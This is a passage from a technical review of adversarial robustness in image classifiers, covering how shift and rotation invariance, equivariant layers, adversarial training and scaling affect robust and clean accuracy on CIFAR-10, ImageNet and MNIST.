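This average depends on the picture only through its mean brightness. If the classifier separates all copies of one picture from all copies of another, the gap between the two sets of scores cannot exceed the difference between their averages. The entries of a weight vector of length 1 sum to at most $\sqrt d$, and reach that sum only when they are all equal. The gap is therefore at most $\sqrt d$ times the difference in mean brightness. Equal weights achieve this limit because they give all copies of a picture the same score. If two pictures have the same mean brightness, no linear classifier can separate all their shifted copies.

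Suppose there are two classes with one picture each, a white dot (+1) and a black dot (−1) in the same place on a grey background (0). The pictures are 2 apart, so an ordinary linear classifier can put its boundary at distance 1 from each. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to weight all pixels equally, so it can use only their sum, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black dot. This reduces the gap from 2 to $2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, the distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/28. An attacker can then cross the boundary by darkening every pixel of the white-dot picture by slightly more than 1/784, about a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The dot is still visible after this change, whereas the attacker would have to erase it to fool the ordinary classifier.

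A shift-invariant rule can have a much larger margin than this if it is nonlinear. For example, a rule that classifies images by the sign of the pixel furthest from grey is exactly shift-invariant, but fooling it takes a change of length 0.71, which fades the white dot to half strength and adds an equally strong black dot somewhere else. No shift-invariant rule can guarantee more for both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt2$ apart. Shift invariance therefore reduces the margin from 1 to 0.71, and restricting the rule to be linear reduces it further to 0.036.

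Singla and colleagues prove that a neural network does not find the better rule in the limit of infinite width, where its predictions become weighted sums of fixed similarity functions, one for each training picture. The two pictures with dots are exact opposites, and the non-linear parts of their similarity functions cancel. A two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions therefore has a linear boundary, and because the network is shift-invariant, that boundary can depend only on mean brightness. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved as predicted: an attack had to move a picture a distance close to 1 to change a fully connected network's classification, but only about $1/\sqrt d$ for the shift-invariant one.

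Rotating a picture leaves a similar quantity unchanged, the average brightness of each ring around its centre. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports that removing these ring averages made a rotation-equivariant quantum classifier consistently more robust, and reduced its clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. This fits the idea that the weakness comes from a fragile average rather than from the symmetry itself. However, the attacks were generated on other models, which usually makes them weaker than attacks with full access to the target.

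### Changing shift invariance in trained networks

The best-controlled test on real pictures uses MNIST networks that differ only in their padding, the extra border around a picture. Each network has one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole digit. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. Padding that continues the picture from its opposite edge lets the filter slide. Singla and colleagues measured shift consistency, the share of pictures that the network classifies the same way after a random shift. It was 18% without padding, 15% with a padding size of 8, 38% with 20 and 98% with 28. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

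This is good evidence that shift invariance can reduce robustness in a trained network, at least in a shallow one trained on simple pictures. MNIST digits are already centred, so shift invariance has little benefit there. Singla and colleagues suggest removing invariances that a task doesn't need.

Their comparisons between architectures support the same conclusion. In each row of the following table, accuracy under PGD fell more slowly for the less shift-invariant networks as the attack budget grew.

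| Dataset | Less shift-invariant (consistency) | More shift-invariant (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected network (29%), AlexNet (35%) | ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) |
| ImageNet, after training on a larger dataset | Vision transformers (78% and 84%) | ResNets (87% and 88%) |

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the padding test. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines them in a completely different way from a ResNet, yet its shift consistency can be within four points of a ResNet's. That difference seems too small to explain a large gap in robustness. Su and colleagues also found AlexNet to be the most robust of their 18 networks, but it has many peculiarities because of its age alone. Singla and colleagues do rule out batch normalisation, which rescales the values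 inside a network during training, as a rival explanation, because AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without it.

### A task where the shift-invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues also built a task with the opposite result. Each input is a list of 2,000 numbers, and each class contains $n$ lists at right angles to one another. The lists are random in the first version and sine and cosine waves in the second, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example.

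| Inputs and network | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lists, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random lists, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

On random lists the convolutional network is two to four times easier to fool, but on waves it is two to three times harder. Singla and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is the number of dimensions. Shifting a random list produces vectors that together span all 2,000 dimensions, while shifting a wave only mixes the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which adds no new dimensions.

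A further test suggests that the margin matters more than the dimension. All lists in a class shared a common component of size $p$, which keeps the classes apart, and only fully connected networks were trained. With no common component, raising $n$ from 50 to 200 reduced the distance to an adversarial example from 0.106 to 0.060. With $p = 0.3$, the same increase in $n$ reduced it only from 0.181 to 0.170. The fall with no common component is roughly what the linear margin predicts. For two classes of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, the best linear boundary lies at distance $1/\sqrt{2n}$ from each vector, which is 0.10 for $n = 50$ and 0.05 for $n = 200$.

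The waves also show that the result for linear classifiers does not hold for every shift-invariant network. Each wave averages to zero, so the classes have the same mean brightness, and no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them. The convolutional network had to find a non-linear rule, which was fairly robust. A wide-margin rule exists for the random lists too, because random lists of 2,000 numbers stay nearly perpendicular however one shifts them, but training did not find it. Robustness therefore depends both on how close a symmetry brings the classes and on which of the remaining differences the network learns to use.

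### Training for rotations and training against attacks

In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant ones, which apply each filter in several orientations. They rotated the training images at random by up to a set angle, which ranged from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. They then measured how often the networks' predictions stayed the same under random rotations and under PGD attacks.

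On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD as the range of training rotations grew. Training on random shifts had the same effect. The average distance to the decision boundary also shrank, which suggests that the drop in robustness was not specific to PGD. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 2/255 changed more than half of the predictions of an ordinary convolutional network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees. A network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees did better, but Kamath and colleagues give its accuracy as only "more than 10%". None of these networks had adversarial training, so the experiment mostly compares how quickly networks with little robustness fail under attack.

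In the reverse experiment, adversarial training with larger perturbations made networks more robust to PGD, but random rotations and shifts changed their predictions more often. Training with TRADES had the same effect. This part of the trade-off is more relevant to practice because it concerns networks with substantial robustness.

When Kamath and colleagues trained a network on shifted pictures and then trained it adversarially at 8/255, it lost the shift invariance it had gained. *Can we have it all?* (2021), the published version of their paper, proposes a curriculum. Each training step transforms a picture at random, attacks the transformed picture and trains on the result, and the changes gradually become harder. They report that this consistently gives a better balance of the two kinds of robustness than simpler combinations. Part of the trade-off therefore came from the training method.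 The curriculum moves networks closer to the best available compromise, but the results don't show that one network can reach the highest level of both kinds of robustness at once.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off, by adapting the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. As before, one strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each reveal a little. The weak features now follow a pattern of plus and minus signs, and a transformation shifts them along while leaving the strong feature in place. Let $S$ be the accuracy on randomly shifted inputs and $A$ the accuracy under attacks of size $4/\sqrt d$. Then

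$$S \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - A).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the strong feature is useless and the two accuracies can add up to at most 100%. If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. The limit arises because the attack can make the weak features of one class look like the shifted weak features of the other. But it can do the same to unshifted inputs, so the same limit applies to clean accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that relying on weak features is dangerous, as Tsipras and colleagues had already shown. It does not show that invariance makes a classifier fragile, since a classifier can be exactly invariant to these shifts and still use only the strong feature.

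Rotating a picture by a quarter turn only moves its pixels, so it does not change the size of a perturbation. If a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns, any attack that works on a picture works equally well on the rotated picture if the attacker rotates the perturbation too. Exact invariance to quarter turns therefore makes a classifier equally robust at all four orientations, but does not determine how robust it is.

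### When the attacker may only rotate and shift

Invariance to rotations and shifts is the right defence against an attacker who rotates and shifts pictures instead of changing pixel values. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove that under certain conditions this robustness does not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

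The proof assumes that the images fall into separate sets, each containing the transformed versions of one original, and that all images in a set have the same label probabilities. The best prediction is then the same throughout the set. A classifier that always makes this prediction minimises its clean loss, and an attacker gains nothing by replacing an image with another from the same set. If every transformed version can also occur as an ordinary input, then under a mild condition on the loss, any classifier with the lowest possible clean loss must be invariant.

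The argument fails for changes to pixel values because the allowed regions overlap. The region within 8/255 of one picture overlaps the region around a slightly different picture, and a chain of these overlapping regions connects a frog to a bird. A classifier that gave one answer throughout each region would have to give the same answer for the frog and the bird. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent every invariant function. In practice, even the ranges for rotations overlap without being identical, because the attacker may turn each test picture by up to 30 degrees from its current position, and two copies of a picture may start at slightly different angles.

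The attack in these experiments could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. It tried a grid of 775 combinations, and a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly, so the measured accuracies are probably close to the true worst case. PGD cannot give the same assurance when an attack can change 3,072 pixel values separately.

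| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst case | SVHN clean | SVHN worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random shifts and rotations, invariance penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of 10 transformations | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of 10 transformations, invariance penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
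| Equivariant network, ordinary augmentation | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Equivariant network, random rotations added | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

The invariance penalty measures how much the network's class probabilities change between a picture and its transformed copy. Adding it to training on the worst of 10 transformations reduced the worst-case error on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 22% (about 20% in the paper's summary). Adding it to random augmentation improved worst-case accuracy more, by about 15 points. Since the network saw the same kinds of transformation with and without the penalty, this is strong evidence that training for invariance itself improves robustness to rotations and shifts.

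The penalty's effect on clean accuracy depends on the dataset. On SVHN, every method with the penalty beat ordinary augmentation, which is consistent with the theorem. House numbers appear at many angles in the original photographs, and a small rotation does not change which digit is shown. On CIFAR-10, the penalty slightly reduced clean accuracy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml expect a gain only where the original photographs vary in orientation, but their theorem predicts no loss in either case. The small loss on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, such as limited data or imperfect training.

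The equivariant network in the last two rows is a ResNet built to be equivariant to shifts, quarter turns and reflections. With ordinary augmentation, it was hardly more robust than an ordinary ResNet, because quarter turns do not include a rotation of 20 degrees. Training on random rotations as well made it much more robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes rotation-equivariant networks as significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks, and the equivariant network in this table did beat the ordinary one when both used the same augmentation. But an ordinary network trained with the penalty matched or beat the equivariant one.

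### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim that equivariance also protects against small changes to pixel values. Their networks have layers equivariant to quarter turns, to changes of scale, or to both. In the parallel design, an ordinary branch and one or two equivariant branches each process the image. The paper tests the equivariant networks, none of them adversarially trained, against FGSM and PGD attacks.

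On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) was 2.5% for the ordinary network, 21.3% with a scale branch, 24.7% with a rotation branch and 29.6% with both. At a budget of 0.04, accuracy was 6.0% with both branches and less than 1% for the ordinary network.

The most striking result comes from a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, they compared it with an ordinary network that did have adversarial training:

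| Budget | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD | Adversarially trained, FGSM | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67.1% | 52.4% | 66.1% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.2% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues' results at a budget of 0.03, just below the usual 8/255, suggest that building in quarter turns is almost as good a defence as adversarial training, but their evaluation is not strong enough to establish such a remarkable result. They did not use AutoAttack, and some undefended networks that Korshunova and colleagues tested also looked robust under PGD until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to zero. PGD beats FGSM at both budgets, as it should, but that does not rule out obfuscated gradients.

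Their results on CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, add to the doubt about whether the robustness comes from the structure of the network. If it did, it should not disappear so easily when the pictures are slightly corrupted. With an attack of 0.01 on top of the corruption, mean accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% with the rotation branch. With both branches it was 3.0%, although this design was the most robust on uncorrupted pictures. At 0.04, no network scored above 0.3% on average.

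The theorems do not explain the reported gains either. One of them states that if a network is equivariant to transformations that preserve distances, the gradient of the lead has the same size at a picture and at its rotated copies. This again makes the network equally sensitive at every orientation, but that sensitivity may be high, since a gradient of 1,000 at all four orientations satisfies the theorem as well as a gradient of 1. The paper nevertheless describes the result as a tighter certified bound under CLEVER, a method that estimates the safe radius $m/L$ from a local estimate of $L$. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not cover the scale branch, because changes of scale do not preserve distances.

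The other theorem splits a perturbation into a part along the picture's orbit and a part perpendicular to it. The gradient barely changes along the orbit. According to the proof, the change from the perpendicular part "is not bounded by symmetry", and this is the part an attacker would use. Even with continuous rotation, the orbit is only a one-dimensional curve, which leaves 3,071 of the frog picture's 3,072 dimensions unconstrained. With quarter turns, the orbit is four separate pictures, so no small perturbation can move along it and the theorem gives no protection against any of them.

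### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the attacker is allowed to change. The networks that Kamath and colleagues trained on rotated pictures became more invariant to rotations, much as the theory of Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml would suggest, but less robust to changes in pixel values. The penalty experiments show only that invariance protects against the transformations it covers, and the equivariant ResNet's poor result shows that it can cover a narrow range.

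How a symmetry affects robustness to changes in pixel values depends on which differences between the classes it leaves for the network to use. In the task with the two dots, the network used mean brightness, which an attacker can change by altering every pixel imperceptibly. In the task with the waves, it had to use the frequencies, which were harder to disguise. Nobody has measured which task photographs of frogs and birds resemble more. The experiments with random rotations suggest that the margin usually shrinks, but they also require a network of the same size to fit much more varied pictures, so the cause could be that extra difficulty instead of the invariance.

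Kamath and colleagues varied the training pictures, while Wang and colleagues changed the architecture, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Equivariant layers could make a network somewhat more robust even if training it on large rotations then makes it less so. Singla and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues used PGD with 10 to 40 steps to show that invariant networks can fail, but this attack is not enough to show that equivariant layers make a network robust. The size of the gap between more and less invariant networks is less certain than the failures themselves, because a stronger attack might lower the scores of the less invariant networks too.

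## Experiments that train for robustness and measure test accuracy

Adversarial training targets small pixel changes without relying on a symmetry, and nearly all high-scoring models on the RobustBench leaderboard use it. Its effect on clean test accuracy is the most direct evidence on whether robust networks also generalise well in practice.

### Current scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. For ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, a method called MIMIR is first on the *RobustBench* list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest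 that any attack known to the leaderboard has produced.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% |
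| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained (2020) | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MixedNUTS | 81.5% | 58.5% |

(A WideResNet-28-10 is a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Swin-L is a large vision transformer.)

MIMIR, which penalises mutual information during pretraining, ranks first, but its lead is too small to give much support to the bottleneck idea. It beats an adversarially trained Swin-L from another group by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 images in the ImageNet evaluation.

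MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table, but the comparison favours MixedNUTS because its own ordinary network is larger. MixedNUTS still shows that one classifier can have about 95% clean and 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### How large the accuracy cost is

How much clean accuracy a robust network loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for 186 networks from RobustBench, comparing each with the best ordinary network on public leaderboards and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

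| Setting | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

These averages cover the whole literature, including failed defences. One CIFAR-10 entry, trained so that its Jacobian resembles a natural image, has 93.8% clean accuracy but only 0.3% robust accuracy, so it lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Another, a five-layer network with provable robustness, has 44.7% clean accuracy.

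The matched column is more useful, but about half of its matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares robust WideResNet-70-16 networks with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. Restricting the CIFAR-100 comparison to exact matches reduces the mean drop in test accuracy from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

The comparison with the best ordinary network reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and that network's far larger training set. Bunzel tried to separate the two effects by excluding networks that used extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%. That score belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet, so the filter evidently failed to exclude it.

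The robust CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a test accuracy 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary network, 2.3 points below the published figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's own WideResNet-28-10. The last two baselines differ only in how they were trained, yet the difference between their accuracies is as large as the smallest of these three gaps.

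### Fragile features that generalise

Why should robustness cost clean accuracy at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks use fragile patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change. For labels $y = \pm1$, the two conditions are

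$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and an attack of size 0.108 reduces this correlation only to 0.79. The same attack changes a weak feature's correlation from 0.054 to −0.054, so the weak feature is useful but not robust.

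Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by building a training set in which only the fragile features match the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the normal training set.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class and used PGD to find a small change that made the network answer with that class. On CIFAR-10, the change had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5.
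3. They relabelled the changed picture with the target class. To a person, the set now looks mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The target class was random in one version. In the other, it was always the next class in the dataset's list, so every frog was labelled "horse".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
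|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with the next class is the stricter test because its training set labels every picture a person would recognise as a frog "horse". A network that relied on those visible features would call every test frog a horse and score zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns that the small changes shared and found them in normal test pictures.

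The main criticisms appeared in a discussion in the journal *Distill* later in 2019. Goh argued that with random targets, the changes might also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. A linear classifier that could use only the features of a robust network scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set, well above chance, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. The same classifier scored below chance on the set with the next class as target. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had built this stricter set partly to rule out such leakage.

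Wallace questioned the interpretation with an experiment that used no perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, kept only the training pictures that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these 18,768 mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He concluded that a network can learn another network's decision rule from its mistakes, and that the original experiment was therefore a case of distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had themselves proposed that the first network's features are passed on to the second. The reply is fair, because in their experiment only the perturbation agrees with the new labels, and it is too small to alter what a person sees.

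Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples be features.

A later objection is that these features may not be general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that fragile features are much less useful to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set containing only a robust network's features, and found that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues retested this with AutoAttack, and most of the robustness disappeared.

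Despite these criticisms, the experiment with wrong labels still supports a narrower claim, that supervised networks can use some fragile features to classify new pictures correctly. This is evidence against the view that robust networks discard only unneeded information, since the discarded features were helping on the test set. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from losing those features.

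### Attacks that stay among realistic pictures

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, separate two kinds of attack. They assume that the realistic pictures of a class lie on a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space, called the data manifold. An ordinary attack may move a picture in any direction. An on-manifold attack instead changes the input $z$ of an image generator $G$ for the picture's own class:

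$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(G(z+\zeta),\, y\big).$$

The attack produces only images that the generator could output, such as a frog in a slightly different pose, and $\eta$ limits how far the attack can move.

They tested this on letters rendered in many fonts, handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces. They knew the manifold exactly for the rendered letters because they had written the generator, but they had to learn the generator for the other datasets. Ordinary adversarial examples tended to leave the manifold, but they also found adversarial examples on it. As they trained on more pictures, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while ordinary attacks remained successful. Training against on-manifold attacks improved test accuracy.

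So robustness and generalisation coincide for on-manifold attacks. This is partly true by definition, because a misclassified realistic picture could have appeared in the test set. Robustness to ordinary attacks did not follow test error, which is more informative because it suggests that either can change without the other. The finding is most secure for the rendered letters. With a learned generator, inaccuracies may make a picture look on-manifold when it is not, and the gain in test accuracy depends on the generator's quality.

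In the experiment on wrong labels, a network learned about normal pictures from ordinary adversarial examples. This is compatible with such examples leaving the manifold if the change that takes a picture off the manifold can also contain a pattern that occurs, more weakly, in real pictures of the target class.

### Robust accuracy that falls during training

Ordinary networks can usually keep training after fitting their training data without losing much test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test accuracy instead peaks shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls, while robust training accuracy continues to rise. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

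The best remedy was to stop training when robust accuracy peaked. Penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation did not clearly improve on this. With early stopping, the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did about as well as the newer methods of the time, including TRADES. The RobustBench scores are consistent with this. Rice and colleagues' network has 53.4% robust accuracy and the TRADES network has 53.1%, though Rice and colleagues' network is wider. Much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 may therefore have come from differences in when researchers stopped training.

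Robust overfitting is also consistent with the view that robust learning needs more data. Network size cannot fully explain this overfitting, because Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had better robust test accuracy even though they can overfit more easily.

### Tasks on which robust training raises accuracy

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ImageNet networks with a range of $\ell_2$ budgets and reused them on twelve other classification datasets, retraining either only the last layer or the whole network. In both cases, robust networks often had higher clean accuracy on the new task than ordinary ones, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet.

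The advantage depends on the budget. Too large a budget lowers ImageNet accuracy so much that transfer suffers, and the best budget varied between datasets. Among networks with the same budget, those with higher clean accuracy on ImageNet transferred better. The effect of the budget helps explain why Terzi and colleagues, who used a single fairly large one, found worse transfer to bird species and dog breeds. A robust network is a good starting point for some tasks, but finding out which tasks requires trying several budgets.

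AdvProp, a training method introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020), raises accuracy on ImageNet itself. It trains a network on both clean and attacked pictures, which produce activations with different statistics. Batch normalisation rescales each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch, so mixing the two kinds of picture in one batch gives values that suit neither. AdvProp therefore keeps separate batch normalisation layers for attacked pictures and shares all other weights. At test time it uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean pictures.

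AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they are hard for networks, by 7.0 points. Larger networks gained more, and small ones did better when trained with a weaker attack. The results show that adversarial examples can be useful data augmentation if the network keeps their statistics separate from those of clean images. AdvProp was designed to improve accuracy on clean images, and the results do not show that the final network resists attacks.

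Robust training does not help with every natural change either. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, and the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy over the corruptions in CIFAR-10C. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, however, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 39.5%, while a wider robust network from Salman and colleagues scored 36.1%.

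### How robustness grows with data and compute

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators. They measured the quality of each set by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of artificial and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The sets ranged from an FID of 35.5 to 1.65. They then fitted the loss on attacked test pictures with the formula

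$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is a floor that neither can lower, though better artificial pictures can.

Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. With good synthetic images, it is best to increase both network size and the number of images at roughly the same rate as the budget grows. With the worst set, more of the budget should go to enlarging the network, because additional poor images help little.

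The formula suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, up from 70.7%. This is better evidence for the formula than the quality of its fit, because the prediction was about networks they had not yet trained. Their best network used more computation and 300 million different artificial images.

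The forecast for much larger scales is less certain because it extends the fitted curve far beyond the data and assumes the same family of networks and the same kind of training. Two versions of the formula also give different minimum losses, 0.48 and 0.52. With perfect artificial pictures and unlimited computation, the curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching the estimated human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used.

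To estimate human accuracy on the attacked test set, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 pictures that the best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy on the whole set is 90.5%, assuming they would classify all the other pictures correctly. Some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their original class, which limits any classifier's accuracy.

The close match between 90.5% and the fitted plateau may be a coincidence. The attack targeted one network, and an attack on a better network would produce different pictures. The 90.5% also reflects ordinary human mistakes. The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures, and on average 25% more of the clean versions. If the 25% means percentage points, they got about 11% of the clean versions wrong, which would account for 3 of the 9.5 points between their score and 100%.

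One later method appeared to beat the record without further training. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step before every activation function that blocks small variations around a feature's mean, which makes the layer exactly invariant to them. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, it scored 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack designed for the added step lowered this to 73.1%, below the 73.7% of the original network. The same happened to two other networks:

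| Original network | Original robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-100 network in the last row, with 75.2% clean accuracy, was also first on that dataset's RobustBench list. These results suggest that the added invariance mainly misled the standard attack. (Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and therefore puts MeanSparse first.)

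Scaling up had produced a larger gain on ImageNet a few months before Bartoldson and colleagues published their study. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer on a web dataset of about a billion captioned pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 71%, which is 11.4 points above the previous $\ell_\infty$ record. This network isn't on the ImageNet list of Croce and colleagues, so that list understates what large-scale training has achieved.

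### Whether the accuracy cost shrinks with scale

There is still a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy when the data and architecture are held fixed. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, increasing the weight on robustness during training raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy for both network sizes tested on CIFAR-10.

More data can raise both. The clearest evidence comes from four networks by Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which RobustBench scored on CIFAR-10:

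| Network | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.5% | 62.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |

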